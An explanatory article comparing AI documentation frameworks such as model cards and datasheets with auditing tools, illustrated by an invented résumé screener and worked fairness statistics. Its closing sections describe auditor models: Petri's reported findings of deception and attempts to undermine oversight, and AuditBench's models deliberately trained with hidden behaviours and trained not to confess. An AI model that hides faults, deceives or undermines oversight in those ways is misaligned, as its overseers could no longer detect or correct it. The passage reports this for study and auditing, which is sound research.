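# Auditing tools for AI systems compared with documentation frameworks such as model cards

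## Two ways to learn about an AI system: reading its record and testing it

People can learn how an artificial intelligence (AI) system behaves by reading what its makers have written about it or by testing it. A documentation framework is a template or set of questions that sets out what the makers of a dataset, model or system should record about it. The best known is the model card, a short structured document on one trained model that covers its intended use, test results and known limits. An auditing tool is software or another instrument used to test an AI system and produce new evidence about it, for example by sending it thousands of inputs and recording the outputs.

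### Datasets, models and systems

A dataset is a collection of examples, such as loan applications with their outcomes. A model is a mathematical function, produced by training on a dataset, that takes an input and returns a prediction, a score or a piece of text. A system is the product people use, which combines one or more models with parts such as a user interface, safety filters and rules for acting on the models' output. Under recital 97 of the European Union's AI Act, a model needs further components of this kind to become a system.

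*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), a proposal from IBM, describes a cloud service that translates speech into speech in another language. Such a service may combine separate models for speech recognition, translation and speech synthesis. The paper adds that a system may be unsafe even when all its parts are safe, and that it may be possible to build a safe system from unsafe parts. A document about one model can therefore be accurate and still leave out what matters about the product.

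Laws try to give model providers and system providers different duties, but the exact boundary between model and system remains in dispute. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) reviews the existing definitions and proposes new ones. The AI Act does not define AI agents, so the European Commission has had to explain that an agent will typically contain a general-purpose model and count as a system, because it usually has some form of interface.

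Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, list several groups who want information about AI models, including developers comparing one model with others, organisations deciding whether to adopt it, policymakers who need to understand how it may fail people, and individuals who may want to seek a remedy for how it affected them. Academics, journalists and civil society groups also investigate systems from outside, often looking for harms that companies have not disclosed. Nearly all of these people know less about a system than its maker does. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, calls this an information asymmetry, since those who would hold a system to account can often get detailed information only if the other side cooperates.

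Documentation narrows that gap only for people who can see it. Winecoff and Bogen (2024) point out in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* that a company may document a system completely without making the information available to outsiders. Much documentation serves readers inside the company, such as compliance staff and engineers who inherit a dataset from another team.

### An invented résumé screener

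In this invented example, a company sells software that screens job applications. Its dataset is 200,000 past applications, each labeled with whether the employer invited the applicant to an interview. The company uses this dataset to train a model that scores résumés from 0 to 100. The full system also includes a program that extracts text from uploaded files, a cut-off score that each employer sets, and a page that shows recruiters the applicants who passed.

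In its published model card, the maker states that it built the model to rank applicants for office jobs in the United States, and that employers should not use it to make final hiring decisions. The maker describes where the training data came from and reports a test on 10,000 applications kept out of training, in which 31% of men and 30% of women passed at a cut-off of 70. It also warns that scores are less reliable for people with long career breaks.

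A university researcher with no ties to the company then tests the system. She has black-box access, which means she can only send inputs to the system and see its outputs. She writes 1,000 résumés and makes two copies of each, identical except that one has a name common among White Americans and the other a name common among Black Americans. With the same cut-off of 70, the system passes 400 of the copies with White-sounding names and 340 of those with Black-sounding names.

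Someone who reads only the card learns what the product is for, what went into it and which weaknesses the maker admits. Some of this would be very hard to learn any other way. Winecoff and Bogen note that facts about process, such as how people labelled the training data or which legal reviews took place, can't be learned by examining a system's components and may be difficult to reconstruct later. But the reader can't tell from the card whether the company counted correctly, or whether it ran other tests and left out the bad results. The card also doesn't cover what happens when an employer in a different line of work sets the cut-off at 85.

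The researcher learns how the working product treated 2,000 applications on the day she sent them, whatever the company believes about it. She does not learn why the gap arose. It could come from the old interview decisions in the training data, the text extractor or something else, and she cannot tell which from outside. She also sees only one stage of hiring, which Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) call a "thin slice" problem in *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*. They cite an analysis of more than 100 field studies of racial discrimination in employment. Only 13 of those studies followed applicants as far as a job offer, and the analysis found substantial further discrimination after the invitation to interview.

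Her result also depends on how she built the test. Real tests of this type are now run at a large scale. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) reports one that used 24,024 pairs of Black and White résumés for each language model. Results vary across such tests, however. As *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) recounts, Vohra and Ravikiran gave models applications in hiring, lending and medical triage that differed only by name. None of their 36 planned comparisons remained statistically significant after they corrected for the number of comparisons. Asking a model to rank applicants instead of rating them changed the results about as much as the demographic cues did. A gap of six percentage points between two sets of names therefore describes this system under this test, and a different test might show a larger gap or none.

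### Claims, evidence and independent checks

The maker claims on the model card that men and women pass at nearly the same rate. It bases this claim on 10,000 test applications, the scores the model gave them and the count of who passed. The card gives readers only two percentages, so they must trust the maker for the rest.

In an independent check, someone other than the maker re-examines the evidence or gathers more. A checker could ask for the 10,000 applications and scores and repeat the count, which would expose an arithmetic error or a false number. Or she could run a new set of applications from men and women to see whether the result holds outside the maker's test data. The university researcher did neither. Her test was about race and the maker's claim was about sex, so both the card and her finding may be correct. Her result adds evidence on a question the card left open.

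Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) call these two activities verification and evaluation in *Frontier AI Auditing*. Verification is confirming whether a specific claim is true, and evaluation is any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation that runs it. Repeating the maker's count is therefore verification. The maker's original test was evaluation, and so is measuring the gap between names, whoever does it.

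A check is meant to provide assurance, which is justified confidence in a claim for people who cannot check it themselves. An applicant rejected by the screener, for example, will never calculate its pass rates herself, so how confident she can reasonably be in a claim about them depends on who did the calculation, what access they had and how thoroughly they looked.

### Evaluations, auditing tools and audits

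People often use "evaluation", "auditing tool" and "audit" interchangeably, but the difference matters when a company announces that its product has passed an audit. In the example, the evaluation measures pass rates for the two sets of names. The auditing tool is the script that generates the paired résumés, submits them and tallies the results. An audit assesses a system or organisation against a stated standard and is carried out by people independent of those who built it. *Closing the AI Accountability Gap* (Raji, Smart et al., 2020) quotes a similar definition from the engineering body IEEE, which describes an audit as an independent evaluation of whether software products and processes conform to the applicable rules, plans and specifications.

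To meet that definition, the researcher would need a standard, such as a law on hiring tools or the company's own published fairness policy, and would have to say whether a six-point gap breaches it. The same script could serve an audit, a student project or the company's own quality control, so using a tool like this can help with an audit but does not amount to one.

In practice, people use both "audit" and "tool" more loosely. Vecchione and colleagues observe that almost any empirical study of an algorithm is now called an audit. In *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024) count as an audit tool any software, service, framework or other artifact that people use to conduct an audit, including templates and checklists. Below, "auditing tool" has the narrower meaning of an instrument that produces new evidence, unless otherwise noted.

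Audits also differ by who conducts them. Internal auditors work for the audited organisation but did not build the system, while external auditors come from outside the organisation. At the screener company, an internal auditor could inspect the training data, compare earlier versions of the model and question the engineers before the product went on sale. External auditors often get only black-box access, and only after launch, when the system may already have turned people away. But internal auditors are paid by the company whose product they may have to criticise.

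Hired consultants fall between internal and external auditors. In *Outsider Oversight*, Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022) write that some people would call a consultant's audit "third party", while others would not count it as external oversight because the company pays for it. They also warn that a company can distort a consultant's findings if it controls their publication. Critics use the term "audit washing" for weak or narrow audits used to make a system or company look accountable.

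### Where the two practices came from

The documentation proposals appeared between 2018 and 2021, and several were modelled on the papers and labels that accompany other products. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2020), which had circulated since 2018, drew on electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet on its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. A dataset's datasheet covers why and how its creators made it, what it contains and how others may use it. *The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) was modelled on the "Nutrition Facts" panel that a US law of 1990 requires on certain foods. Arnold and colleagues based their FactSheets on the supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer gives written assurance that a product meets a standard, usually based on its own tests. Mitchell and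 colleagues designed the model card as a companion to the datasheet. AI companies have since adopted the system card, a longer release document that covers a whole AI system, including its safety tests and safeguards, though Brundage and colleagues note that in practice the labels "model card" and "system card" overlap. A statute backs the food label and international testing standards back the electronic datasheet, but the AI proposals had no equivalent backing. Arnold and colleagues proposed that FactSheets be voluntary at first, and Gebru and colleagues expressly did not intend a datasheet to serve as proof of what a dataset contains.

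Algorithm audits descend from field tests for discrimination. Vecchione and colleagues trace these to the 1940s and 1950s, when American civic groups worked with researchers to document unequal treatment that no civil rights statute yet prohibited. In the 1970s the US Department of Housing and Urban Development sponsored large studies in which testers posed as home seekers to test whether landlords and agents treated Black and White applicants alike. Labour economists later used written applications instead of testers. Bertrand and Mullainathan sent four résumés in response to each of more than 1,300 newspaper job advertisements, and those with White-sounding names drew more callbacks. In *Auditing Algorithms*, Sandvig, Hamilton and colleagues (2014) proposed applying the method to internet platforms. They began with SABRE, an airline reservation system that American Airlines had rigged to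 favour its own flights, until US regulators in 1984 required reservation systems to disclose their ranking criteria on request. They doubted that disclosure would be enough for modern platforms, because nobody can work out what such complicated code will do just by reading it, so they turned to designs that observe what a platform returns to its users. They also expected more resistance than housing researchers had faced, because an audit of a search engine singles out one company, whereas a housing study estimated how common discrimination was among landlords in general.

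### The questions that follow

An employer deciding whether to buy the résumé screener may have both the maker's model card and the researcher's test results. How far it can rely on either depends on what makers are asked to record, what the tools can measure, and where documentation ends and testing begins. That boundary is unclear for a checklist that auditors fill in, or for software that writes test results straight into a model card. Another question is how funders and open-source projects have divided their effort between documentation and testing. The arguments that neither can replace the other also need examining. If both are right, someone has to work out who should check what developers write, and with what access.

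## What documentation frameworks record

The template that the résumé screener's maker followed partly determines what an employer can learn from its model card. Mitchell and colleagues proposed a model card of one or two pages with nine sections, which they expected developers to adapt to the model and its readers. Other researchers and companies have written templates for datasets, cloud services and whole systems.

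### The nine sections of a model card

A model card opens with model details, such as who built the model and when, which version it is, how the developers trained it and where to send questions. The next section, on intended use, covers the tasks and users the developers had in mind and the uses they consider out of scope. Mitchell and colleagues borrowed the idea of listing out-of-scope uses from warning labels on food and toys.

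Developers list under "factors" anything that may make the model perform better or worse. These can be groups of people, instruments (a face detector may depend on the camera) or environments (a face detector may fail in poor light). Developers also state which of these factors their results cover, and explain why they left any out. In the metrics section, they explain how they measured performance and why they chose those measures. Two more sections describe the evaluation data and the training data. If the training data is proprietary, Mitchell and colleagues ask for at least the basic distribution of groups within it.

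The results go in the quantitative analyses section. The card ends with ethical considerations, such as sensitive data and possible harms, and with caveats and recommendations, such as groups missing from the test data.

"Model Cards for Model Reporting" includes two sample cards. One, for a model that detects smiles in photographs, lists race and skin type as relevant factors but reports results only by gender and age, because the public dataset used had no labels for the other two. The other, for Perspective API's classifier of "toxic" online comments, compares two versions of the model. Version 1 performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 performed much more evenly across such terms. A card written for one version would have misled users of the other, so Mitchell and colleagues want a new card with every release.

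### Scores broken down by group

Disaggregated results are scores reported separately for each group. Mitchell and colleagues made them central to the model card because a single average can hide a large failure for one group.

Suppose the maker of the résumé screener checks how often the model agrees with employers' past decisions about whom to interview. Using the same 10,000 test applications and the same cut-off of 70, it gets these invented results:

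| Applicants | Applications | Model agreed with employer | Accuracy | Invited by employer | Invited by employer but rejected by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No long career break | 9,000 | 8,100 | 90% | 2,800 | 448 (16%) |
| Long career break | 1,000 | 600 | 60% | 300 | 240 (80%) |
| Everyone | 10,000 | 8,700 | 87% | 3,100 | 688 (22%) |

The overall accuracy of 87% is close to the 90% for people without a long break because they make up nine-tenths of the test. It doesn't show that the model is wrong about two in five people with a long break.

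Accuracy also counts all mistakes equally. The last column gives the false negative rate, the share of people the employer invited whom the model would have rejected. It is five times as high for applicants with long career breaks as for everyone else. The model's other mistakes are false positives, people it passes although the employer did not invite them. An applicant has more reason to worry about false negatives, while a recruiter short of time may care more about false positives. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting all the error rates and explaining which ones the developers prioritized.

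Breaking results down by one factor at a time can still miss a problem. If the same 10,000 applications fall into four equal groups, the model could be 92% accurate for younger men and older women but 82% accurate for older men and younger women. Its accuracy would then be exactly 87% for men, for women, for younger applicants and for older applicants. Only a table that combines sex with age would show the ten-point gap. Mitchell and colleagues call such combined results intersectional and illustrate the need for them with a 1976 lawsuit in which Black women accused General Motors of discrimination in hiring. The judges reasoned that the company hired many women as secretaries and many Black people in its factories. But the secretaries were White and the factory workers were men.

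Dividing people into finer groups leaves fewer in each, which makes the error rates less certain. With 300 invited applicants, the 80% false negative rate has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points either way, compared with about 14 points with 30 applicants. Mitchell and colleagues therefore ask for confidence intervals where possible. Developers also need to know who belongs to which group, which can mean holding sensitive data about race or gender. The paper recommends using labels people gave themselves, or else stating clearly that someone assigned the labels by appearance.

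### A card for the résumé screener

The table below shows the screener's published card under the nine headings. The last column marks whether each entry mainly reports a choice by the maker, a fact about where something came from, or a measurement.

| Section | What the maker writes | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 3, trained in 2025, scores résumés from 0 to 100 | Origin |
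| Intended use | Ranking applicants for office jobs in the United States; not for final hiring decisions | Choice |
| Factors | Sex, race and career breaks may affect scores; results cover sex only | Choice |
| Metrics | Share of applicants who score at least 70 | Choice |
| Evaluation data | 10,000 past applications kept out of training | Origin |
| Training data | Past applications, each with the employer's decision on whether to interview | Origin |
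| Quantitative analyses | 31% of men and 30% of women passed | Measurement |
| Ethical considerations | Past decisions may reflect prejudice; the maker used them for lack of a better record of who was suitable | Choice |
| Caveats and recommendations | Scores are less reliable for people with long career breaks | Measurement, without the figure |

Some entries are mixed. The evaluation data have an origin, for example, but somebody also chose those 10,000 applications over others.

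The three kinds of statement call for different checks. Anyone with the model and the test data can repeat a measurement. A checker usually needs the maker's own files to confirm a fact of origin. A statement of intended use is a declaration, so a checker can only compare it with how the company sells the product.

Only one row of this card contains results that someone could recalculate. The maker presumably measured something before warning about career breaks, but readers can't tell whether "less reliable" means 85% accuracy or the 60% in the earlier table. Mitchell and colleagues suggested that digital cards include a slider showing results at different thresholds, which would help readers who plan to use a cut-off other than 70.

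### Datasheets and data statements

The training data get one row in that table. Gebru and colleagues propose a much longer document for the dataset alone, with seven groups of questions that follow its life from planning to upkeep. These are paraphrased samples:

| Group | Sample question |
|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did the creators make the dataset, and who paid for it? |
| Composition | If the data are a sample of something larger, how representative are they? |
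| Collection process | Did the people in the data know about the collection and consent to it? |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data as well as the cleaned version? |
| Uses | Are there tasks for which nobody should use the dataset? |
| Distribution | What licence or terms of use apply? |
| Maintenance | Who will correct errors, and how will users hear about it? |

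The question about consent could be uncomfortable for the screener's maker, because the applicants sent their résumés to employers and probably did not expect a software company to train a model on them. A reader could not learn from the model card whether anyone had asked the applicants for permission.

Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year, partly by watching product teams at two large US technology companies try to answer them. They reworded questions that invited a bare yes or no. Teams tended to avoid the legal and ethical questions when these had their own section, so the researchers spread them among the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked factual questions instead, so that engineers would not have to make legal judgements.

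The model card has a separate ethics section near the end. Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) suggest in *Model Cards Revisited* that the section's vagueness and position may help explain why published cards often contain little detail on ethics. Their conjecture fits what Gebru and colleagues saw in the product teams.

The datasheet remains a standard recommendation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) advises organisations not to admit any training dataset to their registries without one. It also says the datasheet should record why the creators filled in missing values as they did, so that later users don't have to work out the reason themselves.

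*Data Statements for Natural Language Processing* (Bender and Friedman, 2018) proposed a more specialised document for datasets of speech and writing. A data statement describes the speakers or writers, including their age, gender, ethnicity, native language and socioeconomic status. It gives similar details about the annotators who labelled the data, since their backgrounds affect how they interpret what they read. Other entries cover the variety of the language (English as spoken in Palo Alto, for instance), the setting in which people spoke or wrote, and the reasons for selecting these texts.

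Bender and Friedman argue that developers need this information because language systems tend to work best for people who resemble those in the training data. Researchers often left out far more basic facts, such as which language they studied. Bender and Friedman cite surveys of two conferences in which between 33% and 81% of papers did not name the language, which always appeared to be English. They want a full data statement with each new dataset and a summary of 60 to 100 words in every later paper that uses it. In the screener's case, the annotators are in effect the employers who decided whom to interview, and a data statement would prompt the maker to describe them too.

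### FactSheets and system cards

None of these documents covers the screener's text extractor or the product as employers buy it. Arnold and colleagues designed FactSheets for an entire AI service, since customers deal with the service and rarely with the models inside it. Some FactSheet questions resemble those on a model card. Others cover security, such as whether anyone has tested the service against deliberate attacks, and lineage, which is the history of the versions, data and retraining behind the service. If a supplier builds on another company's model, the supplier's FactSheet should include information from that company.

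Under the FactSheets rules, suppliers may also add new test results but not remove old ones, and they must issue a new version of the document when the service changes. A supplier that followed these rules could still decline to publish a bad result in the first place. Arnold and colleagues wanted the industry to standardise metrics and test conditions, so that suppliers could not choose the ones that made their products look best.

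Puhlfürß and colleagues compared model cards, FactSheets and a third framework with 26 sets of guidelines on AI ethics. The guidelines often call on developers to explain how they will keep a model accurate as the world changes. Of the three frameworks, only FactSheets include a question about this.

System cards also cover a whole AI system, but companies have used the name for different things. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) introduced a prototype that explained to the public how Instagram ranks the posts in a person's feed. Meta pointed out that the same kind of image classifier might help remove harmful posts in one system and recommend posts in another, so a card about the classifier alone would not explain either product. It also acknowledged that its systems change constantly, that simplifying a technical description can make it wrong,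 and that too much detail could help attackers.

In the documentation tradition, a developer publishes its safety findings when it releases a model. OpenAI did this with its system card for DALL-E 2, which *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023) uses as an example. More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 opens with a summary of tests the company ran before release.

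*Blueprints of Trust*, by Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues at the software company Red Hat (2025), divides the usual contents of a system card into four categories: the system's purpose and intended use, details of the model and data, evaluation results, and limitations and known biases. The system card would include the model card or link to it. The paper also proposes giving each safety hazard in AI systems its own identifier, as computer security engineers do for publicly known software flaws. A system card could then list the hazards its developers had fixed.

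### What the authors want documentation to achieve

All the frameworks are meant to inform the people who use a dataset, model or service. Arnold and colleagues make an economic case for this, comparing the market for AI services to a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones. They hoped that suppliers would publish FactSheets to win customers' trust and that competitors would then have to do the same. Gebru and colleagues add that researchers could use a good datasheet to reconstruct a dataset they can't obtain.

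Documentation is also meant to make developers think about possible problems early. Gebru and colleagues want dataset creators to read all the questions before collecting any data, so that they can still change their plans if an answer troubles them. Similarly, Meta says Instagram's earlier use of model cards was mainly meant to get teams to consider unintended consequences before a launch. These aims don't show whether documentation has this effect in practice.

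Documentation can also support an audit. Arnold and colleagues wanted regulators and the people a service affects to be able to find out which version was running on a given date, what data its makers trained it on and how its accuracy had changed. An applicant whom the screener rejected in March may need the version used then, which the company could have replaced by the time she complains. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy depends on the honesty of the people who write it. They doubted that anyone could soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading ones, so they recommended independent audits as well.

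These aims lead to different views on automation. Gebru and colleagues oppose generating datasheets automatically because developers reflect on the questions only if they answer them themselves. Arnold and colleagues, who are more concerned with giving buyers and auditors a complete record, find FactSheets laborious to write by hand and expect software to fill in nearly all of them.

### How developers produce cards now

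Many developers share their models on a large website run by the company Hugging Face. *Model Cards*, part of the company's documentation, describes a card as a text file named README.md. The file starts with metadata, short labelled entries that software can read, such as the licence, the languages, the training datasets and the base model that the developers adapted, followed by ordinary text. The metadata lets visitors search the website for models trained on a particular dataset, for example. Developers can click a button to fill an empty file with a template and placeholders. Hugging Face recommends completing as many sections as possible but does not require a card.

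Software already writes some of this documentation. Many programming libraries add metadata when a developer uploads a model, and the Hugging Face website can infer whether the model is, for example, a fine-tuned or compressed version of another. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results* describes a newer feature that keeps test scores in separate files, each with the name of the benchmark, the score and, optionally, a date and a link to the evidence. People can also submit scores for others' models, and the website labels those scores as coming from the community.

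A common format makes cards easier to compare, and some researchers now want to score them. *Human-aligned AI Model Cards with Weighted Hierarchy Architecture* (Yang, Wen and colleagues, 2025) extracts 217 items of information from the documentation of 240 popular AI projects and groups them into eight modules. Its scoring system, based largely on how often those projects report each item, shows developers which items to fill in first and how much is enough.

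A score like this measures how much a developer has written, so a card full of false statements could score well. Yang and colleagues find that developers report too much about performance and too little about risk, and a baseline drawn from common practice could reproduce that imbalance. Dividing the items into modules should at least make a thin section on risk easier to spot. One person coded the material and rechecked a sample after at least two weeks, so another researcher might have divided it differently.

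*AdaQE-CG* (Zhang, Sattari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for generating whole cards in two stages. First, a language model searches the scientific paper about a model and the model's Hugging Face page for the information each field needs. If the answer is incomplete, it writes a new query and searches again, stopping when further searches add little. The system then fills any fields that are still empty by finding cards for similar models and using their contents to write entries.

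To test the system, Zhang and colleagues had six graduate students annotate 600 model cards and 600 dataset cards. When a language model judged the results, the system's dataset cards scored higher than human-written ones, and its model cards scored about the same. Human judges consistently ranked the system second among the methods compared.

### What a generated card can know

These results show that software can collect and summarise what developers have already published. The annotators worked from the same kind of material (papers, Hugging Face pages and software-drafted cards), so a high score means that a card agrees with the public record. If the screener's maker had miscounted the women who passed, a generator would copy the mistake, and a judge comparing the card with the maker's paper would mark the entry correct.

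Filling gaps from similar models is riskier. Suppose the screener's maker had published nothing about its training data, and the generator found five other résumé-ranking models trained on applications from technology companies. It might write that the screener's data came from technology companies too. That is a reasonable guess based on similar products, but a reader would take it as a fact about the screener. If the field were left empty, an employer would at least know to ask.

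Software that runs while developers build a model can record much more, including the exact version of the dataset, the training settings and the output of every test, even tests that the developers might later prefer to leave out. Arnold and colleagues had this kind of automation in mind, and it may well be more reliable than an engineer's memory for recording origins and measurements.

The reasons for choices are harder to capture automatically. A log can record that the maker tested the screener at a cut-off of 70. But a generator cannot recover why the maker picked 70, or why it accepted past interview decisions as a stand-in for suitability, unless someone wrote the reasons down. A language model can produce a plausible reason on request, but it would not be the maker's, and nobody at the company would have had to think of one.

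## What auditing tools do

Auditing tools make new observations about an AI system, whereas software that drafts model cards works from text that developers have already published. Auditing tools therefore need something from the system itself, such as its outputs, past decisions or internal workings. Four kinds of auditing tool are common.

| Kind of tool | What the user supplies | What comes out | Access it takes |
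|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation harness | A model, test questions and a scoring rule | Scores and a record of each answer | Black-box access; some tests also need the model's word probabilities |
| Fairness toolkit | A table of decisions with each person's group | Selection and error rates for each group | The decisions alone |
| Field-data tool | Simulated accounts, volunteers or a list of web pages | A record of what a live service showed | The access an ordinary user has |
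| Auditor model | A scenario to try or a behaviour to look for | Conversations with scores | Black-box access; some versions also need the model's internals |

### Evaluation harnesses

An evaluation harness is a program that runs a model on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, under the same conditions each time. One of the best known is the Language Model Evaluation Harness from the non-profit research group EleutherAI. The user names a model and a task. A configuration file for the task specifies where the questions are, how to word them as prompts and how to score the answers. The harness sends the prompts, scores the answers and reports the average score with a standard error, an estimate of how much the average might change with a different sample of questions.

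For multiple-choice questions, the harness often doesn't have the model write an answer. It calculates the probability the model assigns to each option as a continuation of the question and counts the most probable option as the model's answer. Many commercial services don't reveal these probabilities, so outsiders can't test them this way.

Small choices in scoring can change the result. Suppose one option is two words long and has a log-probability of −4, while another is eight words long and has −8 (numbers closer to zero mean more probable). The short option scores higher in total, but the long one scores higher per word (−1 versus −2). Two people can therefore report different accuracy for the same model on the same questions without either making a mistake.

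Inspect is a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government research body. It splits a test into a dataset, a solver and a scorer. The solver can be a single prompt, or it can let the model work as an agent for many steps in an isolated environment. The scorer can compare the answer with a known solution or use another language model to grade it. Inspect logs every message, so a reviewer can see how the model arrived at a score. In June 2026, UK AISI also began releasing other parts of the software behind its evaluations.

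The résumé screener's maker could use a test harness to check whether its text extractor reads job titles correctly in 500 files. The score would measure how well that version of the extractor works on those files, but would provide little evidence about which applicants the whole product rejects.

### Fairness toolkits and the impact ratio

Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, and AI Fairness 360, from IBM, are free programming libraries for comparing how a system treats different groups. The user supplies a table with one row per person, showing the person's group, the system's decision and, if known, the correct outcome. The library then calculates rates for each group. An outsider who obtains the decisions can do this without access to the model. If the table includes correct outcomes, the library can also compare false negative rates, such as those for applicants with career breaks.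 Both libraries also include methods for reducing gaps between groups.

These toolkits are popular, but they cover only part of an audit. Ojewale and colleagues cite a survey of 152 audit practitioners in which 62% used existing tools such as AI Fairness 360, but only 7% followed a standardised framework for the whole audit.

Both libraries can calculate the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose the screener passes 80 of 200 applicants in group A and 42 of 150 in group B. The rates are 40% and 28%, so group B's impact ratio is 28 ÷ 40 = 0.70. US federal agencies adopted a rule of thumb in 1978 that treats a ratio below four-fifths, or 0.80, as a sign of possible discrimination. New York City's law on automated hiring tools, covered in a later section, also relies on impact ratios.

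Suppose a smaller employer passes 20 of 50 applicants in group A and 7 of 25 in group B. The rates and ratio are the same as before, but the evidence is much weaker. If the employer had passed one more person from group B, that group's rate would have been 32% and the ratio exactly 0.80. The larger employer would have needed to pass six more.

A significance test measures this difference. It asks how often chance would produce a gap at least this large if the system really passed both groups at the same rate. The first step is to estimate that common rate from everyone together, which for the larger employer is 122 of 350, or 34.9%. The standard error of the gap is then

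√(0.349 × 0.651 × (1/200 + 1/150)) = 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points.

Dividing the 12-point gap by 5.1 gives a z-score of 2.33, which corresponds to a probability (the p-value) of about 0.02.

| | Larger employer | Smaller employer |
|---|---|---|
| Group A passed | 80 of 200 (40%) | 20 of 50 (40%) |
| Group B passed | 42 of 150 (28%) | 7 of 25 (28%) |
| Impact ratio | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Standard error of the gap | 5.1 points | 11.8 points |
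| z-score | 2.33 | 1.02 |
| p-value | 0.02 | 0.31 |
| 95% confidence interval for the ratio | 0.51 to 0.95 | 0.34 to 1.43 |

Chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in 50 at the larger employer and nearly one time in three at the smaller one. The smaller employer's result doesn't show that the screener is fair, since 75 decisions are too few to tell. The larger employer's figures suggest that the screener passes group B less often, but they are weaker evidence that the true ratio is below four-fifths, because its confidence interval includes 0.80.

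A difference can also be statistically significant when the ratio is above the four-fifths threshold. In the university researcher's test, 340 of 1,000 applications with one set of names passed, compared with 400 of 1,000 with the other, a ratio of 0.85. Because she sent identical pairs, the proper test uses only the pairs in which one copy passed and the other didn't, and the p-value can't exceed about 0.03 however many such pairs there were. An employer that checked only the ratio would miss a gap that is unlikely to be due to chance.

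Neither calculation shows why a gap exists. In real applications, the two groups might differ in experience or in the jobs they apply for. The researcher's identical résumés rule out those differences, which is one reason to run an experiment even when the real decisions are already available.

### Simulated users, donated data and scraping

Some systems give each person different results, so outsiders have no central table of them. Researchers instead collect data from the live service.

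Some auditing tools simulate users. The software opens many browser sessions, gives them profiles that differ in one respect, has them behave identically and records what each one sees. In *Automated Experiments on Ad Privacy Settings*, Datta, Tschantz and Datta (2015) set the gender in Google's ad settings to male for some simulated users and female for others, then had all of them visit job websites. Google showed the male group ads for a career-coaching service promising high-paid executive jobs 1,852 times, and showed them to the female group 318 times. Since the software had assigned gender at random, the setting very probably caused the difference. But the researchers could not tell whether the advertiser had targeted men, Google's software had learned to show men the ads more often, or other advertisers had outbid the service for ad space shown to women. Simulated users also lack the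 long histories that shape what real people see.

Data donation records what real people see. Volunteers install a browser extension or download their own data from a platform and send it to researchers. For *YouTube Regrets* (2021), the software maker Mozilla asked volunteers to report videos they wished they had not watched. Volunteers were 40% more likely to report a video YouTube had recommended than one they had searched for. This comparison is more useful than the share of reported videos that came from recommendations (71%), because the volunteers may have found about 71% of everything they watched that way. Even so, people who volunteer for such a project may be unusually worried about YouTube.

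Scraping means using software to copy large numbers of web pages. A researcher could copy every job advertisement on a public website each day and count how many state a salary. Scraping collects a lot of data at low cost, but it misses whatever the site shows only to logged-in users. A redesign can break the software, and a site's terms of use may forbid automated copying.

### Models that audit other models

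Some behaviour appears only in long conversations, or when a model works as an agent with email, files and other software. Writing test scenarios for this behaviour and reading the transcripts takes people a long time, so researchers now give much of the work to another language model.

Petri, which Anthropic launched in October 2025, uses three models. A researcher writes a seed instruction, such as "see whether the assistant hides a mistake from its manager". An auditor model turns the instruction into a scenario and talks to the target, the model under test. The auditor plays the user, invents software tools for the target and makes up the results those tools return. It can also rewind the conversation and try another approach. A judge model then scores the transcript for various kinds of concerning behaviour, and the researcher reads the most interesting transcripts and revises the seeds.

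In the launch test, Anthropic ran Petri on 14 models with 111 seed instructions and found deception, attempts to undermine oversight and cooperation with human misuse, among other behaviours. It has used Petri to assess every Claude model since Claude Sonnet 4.5. The current version, Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri*, comes with more than 170 seed instructions. Petri's makers call these runs audits, although in the stricter sense they are evaluations. Anthropic's use of Petri on its own models is also not independent.

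Petri searches broadly, while Anthropic's Bloom measures how often a model shows one chosen behaviour. Bloom interprets the user's description of the behaviour, writes many scenarios to provoke it, runs them in parallel with a model playing the user and the tools, and has a judge score each transcript. The main result is the elicitation rate, the share of conversations that score above a chosen threshold. This rate doesn't measure how often the behaviour occurs in ordinary conversations, because the scenarios are designed to provoke it.

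### How often auditor models find hidden behaviour

To test how well auditor models work, researchers need models whose faults they already know. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 such models by retraining Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. Each had one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's interests in policy discussions, or praising the work of Anthropic researchers while treating everyone else normally.

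The researchers planted each behaviour in some models with example conversations that displayed it, and in others with invented documents that described it. They then used one of two methods to train each model not to confess when questioned. They applied all four combinations of these methods to each of the 14 behaviours, which produced the 56 models.

An investigator agent, running on Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned each model until it had produced 25,000 tokens (pieces of words) and then made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. It succeeded if another model judged any of the ten to be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues ran it 16 times on every model with each of 13 sets of tools.

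The agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone. Adding the best tool, in which a helper model writes many different texts for the target to continue and the agent receives all the results, raised this to 58.0%. Without the helper, the same technique was no better than chat, partly because the agent never tried it in two-thirds of the runs where it was available.

Tools that read or alter the target's internal activity did worse than the best black-box tools, even though they require much more access. One that adjusts a model's internal activity towards honesty cut the success rate to 22.3%. The adjusted models often reported faults they did not have, and the agent wasted time investigating them.

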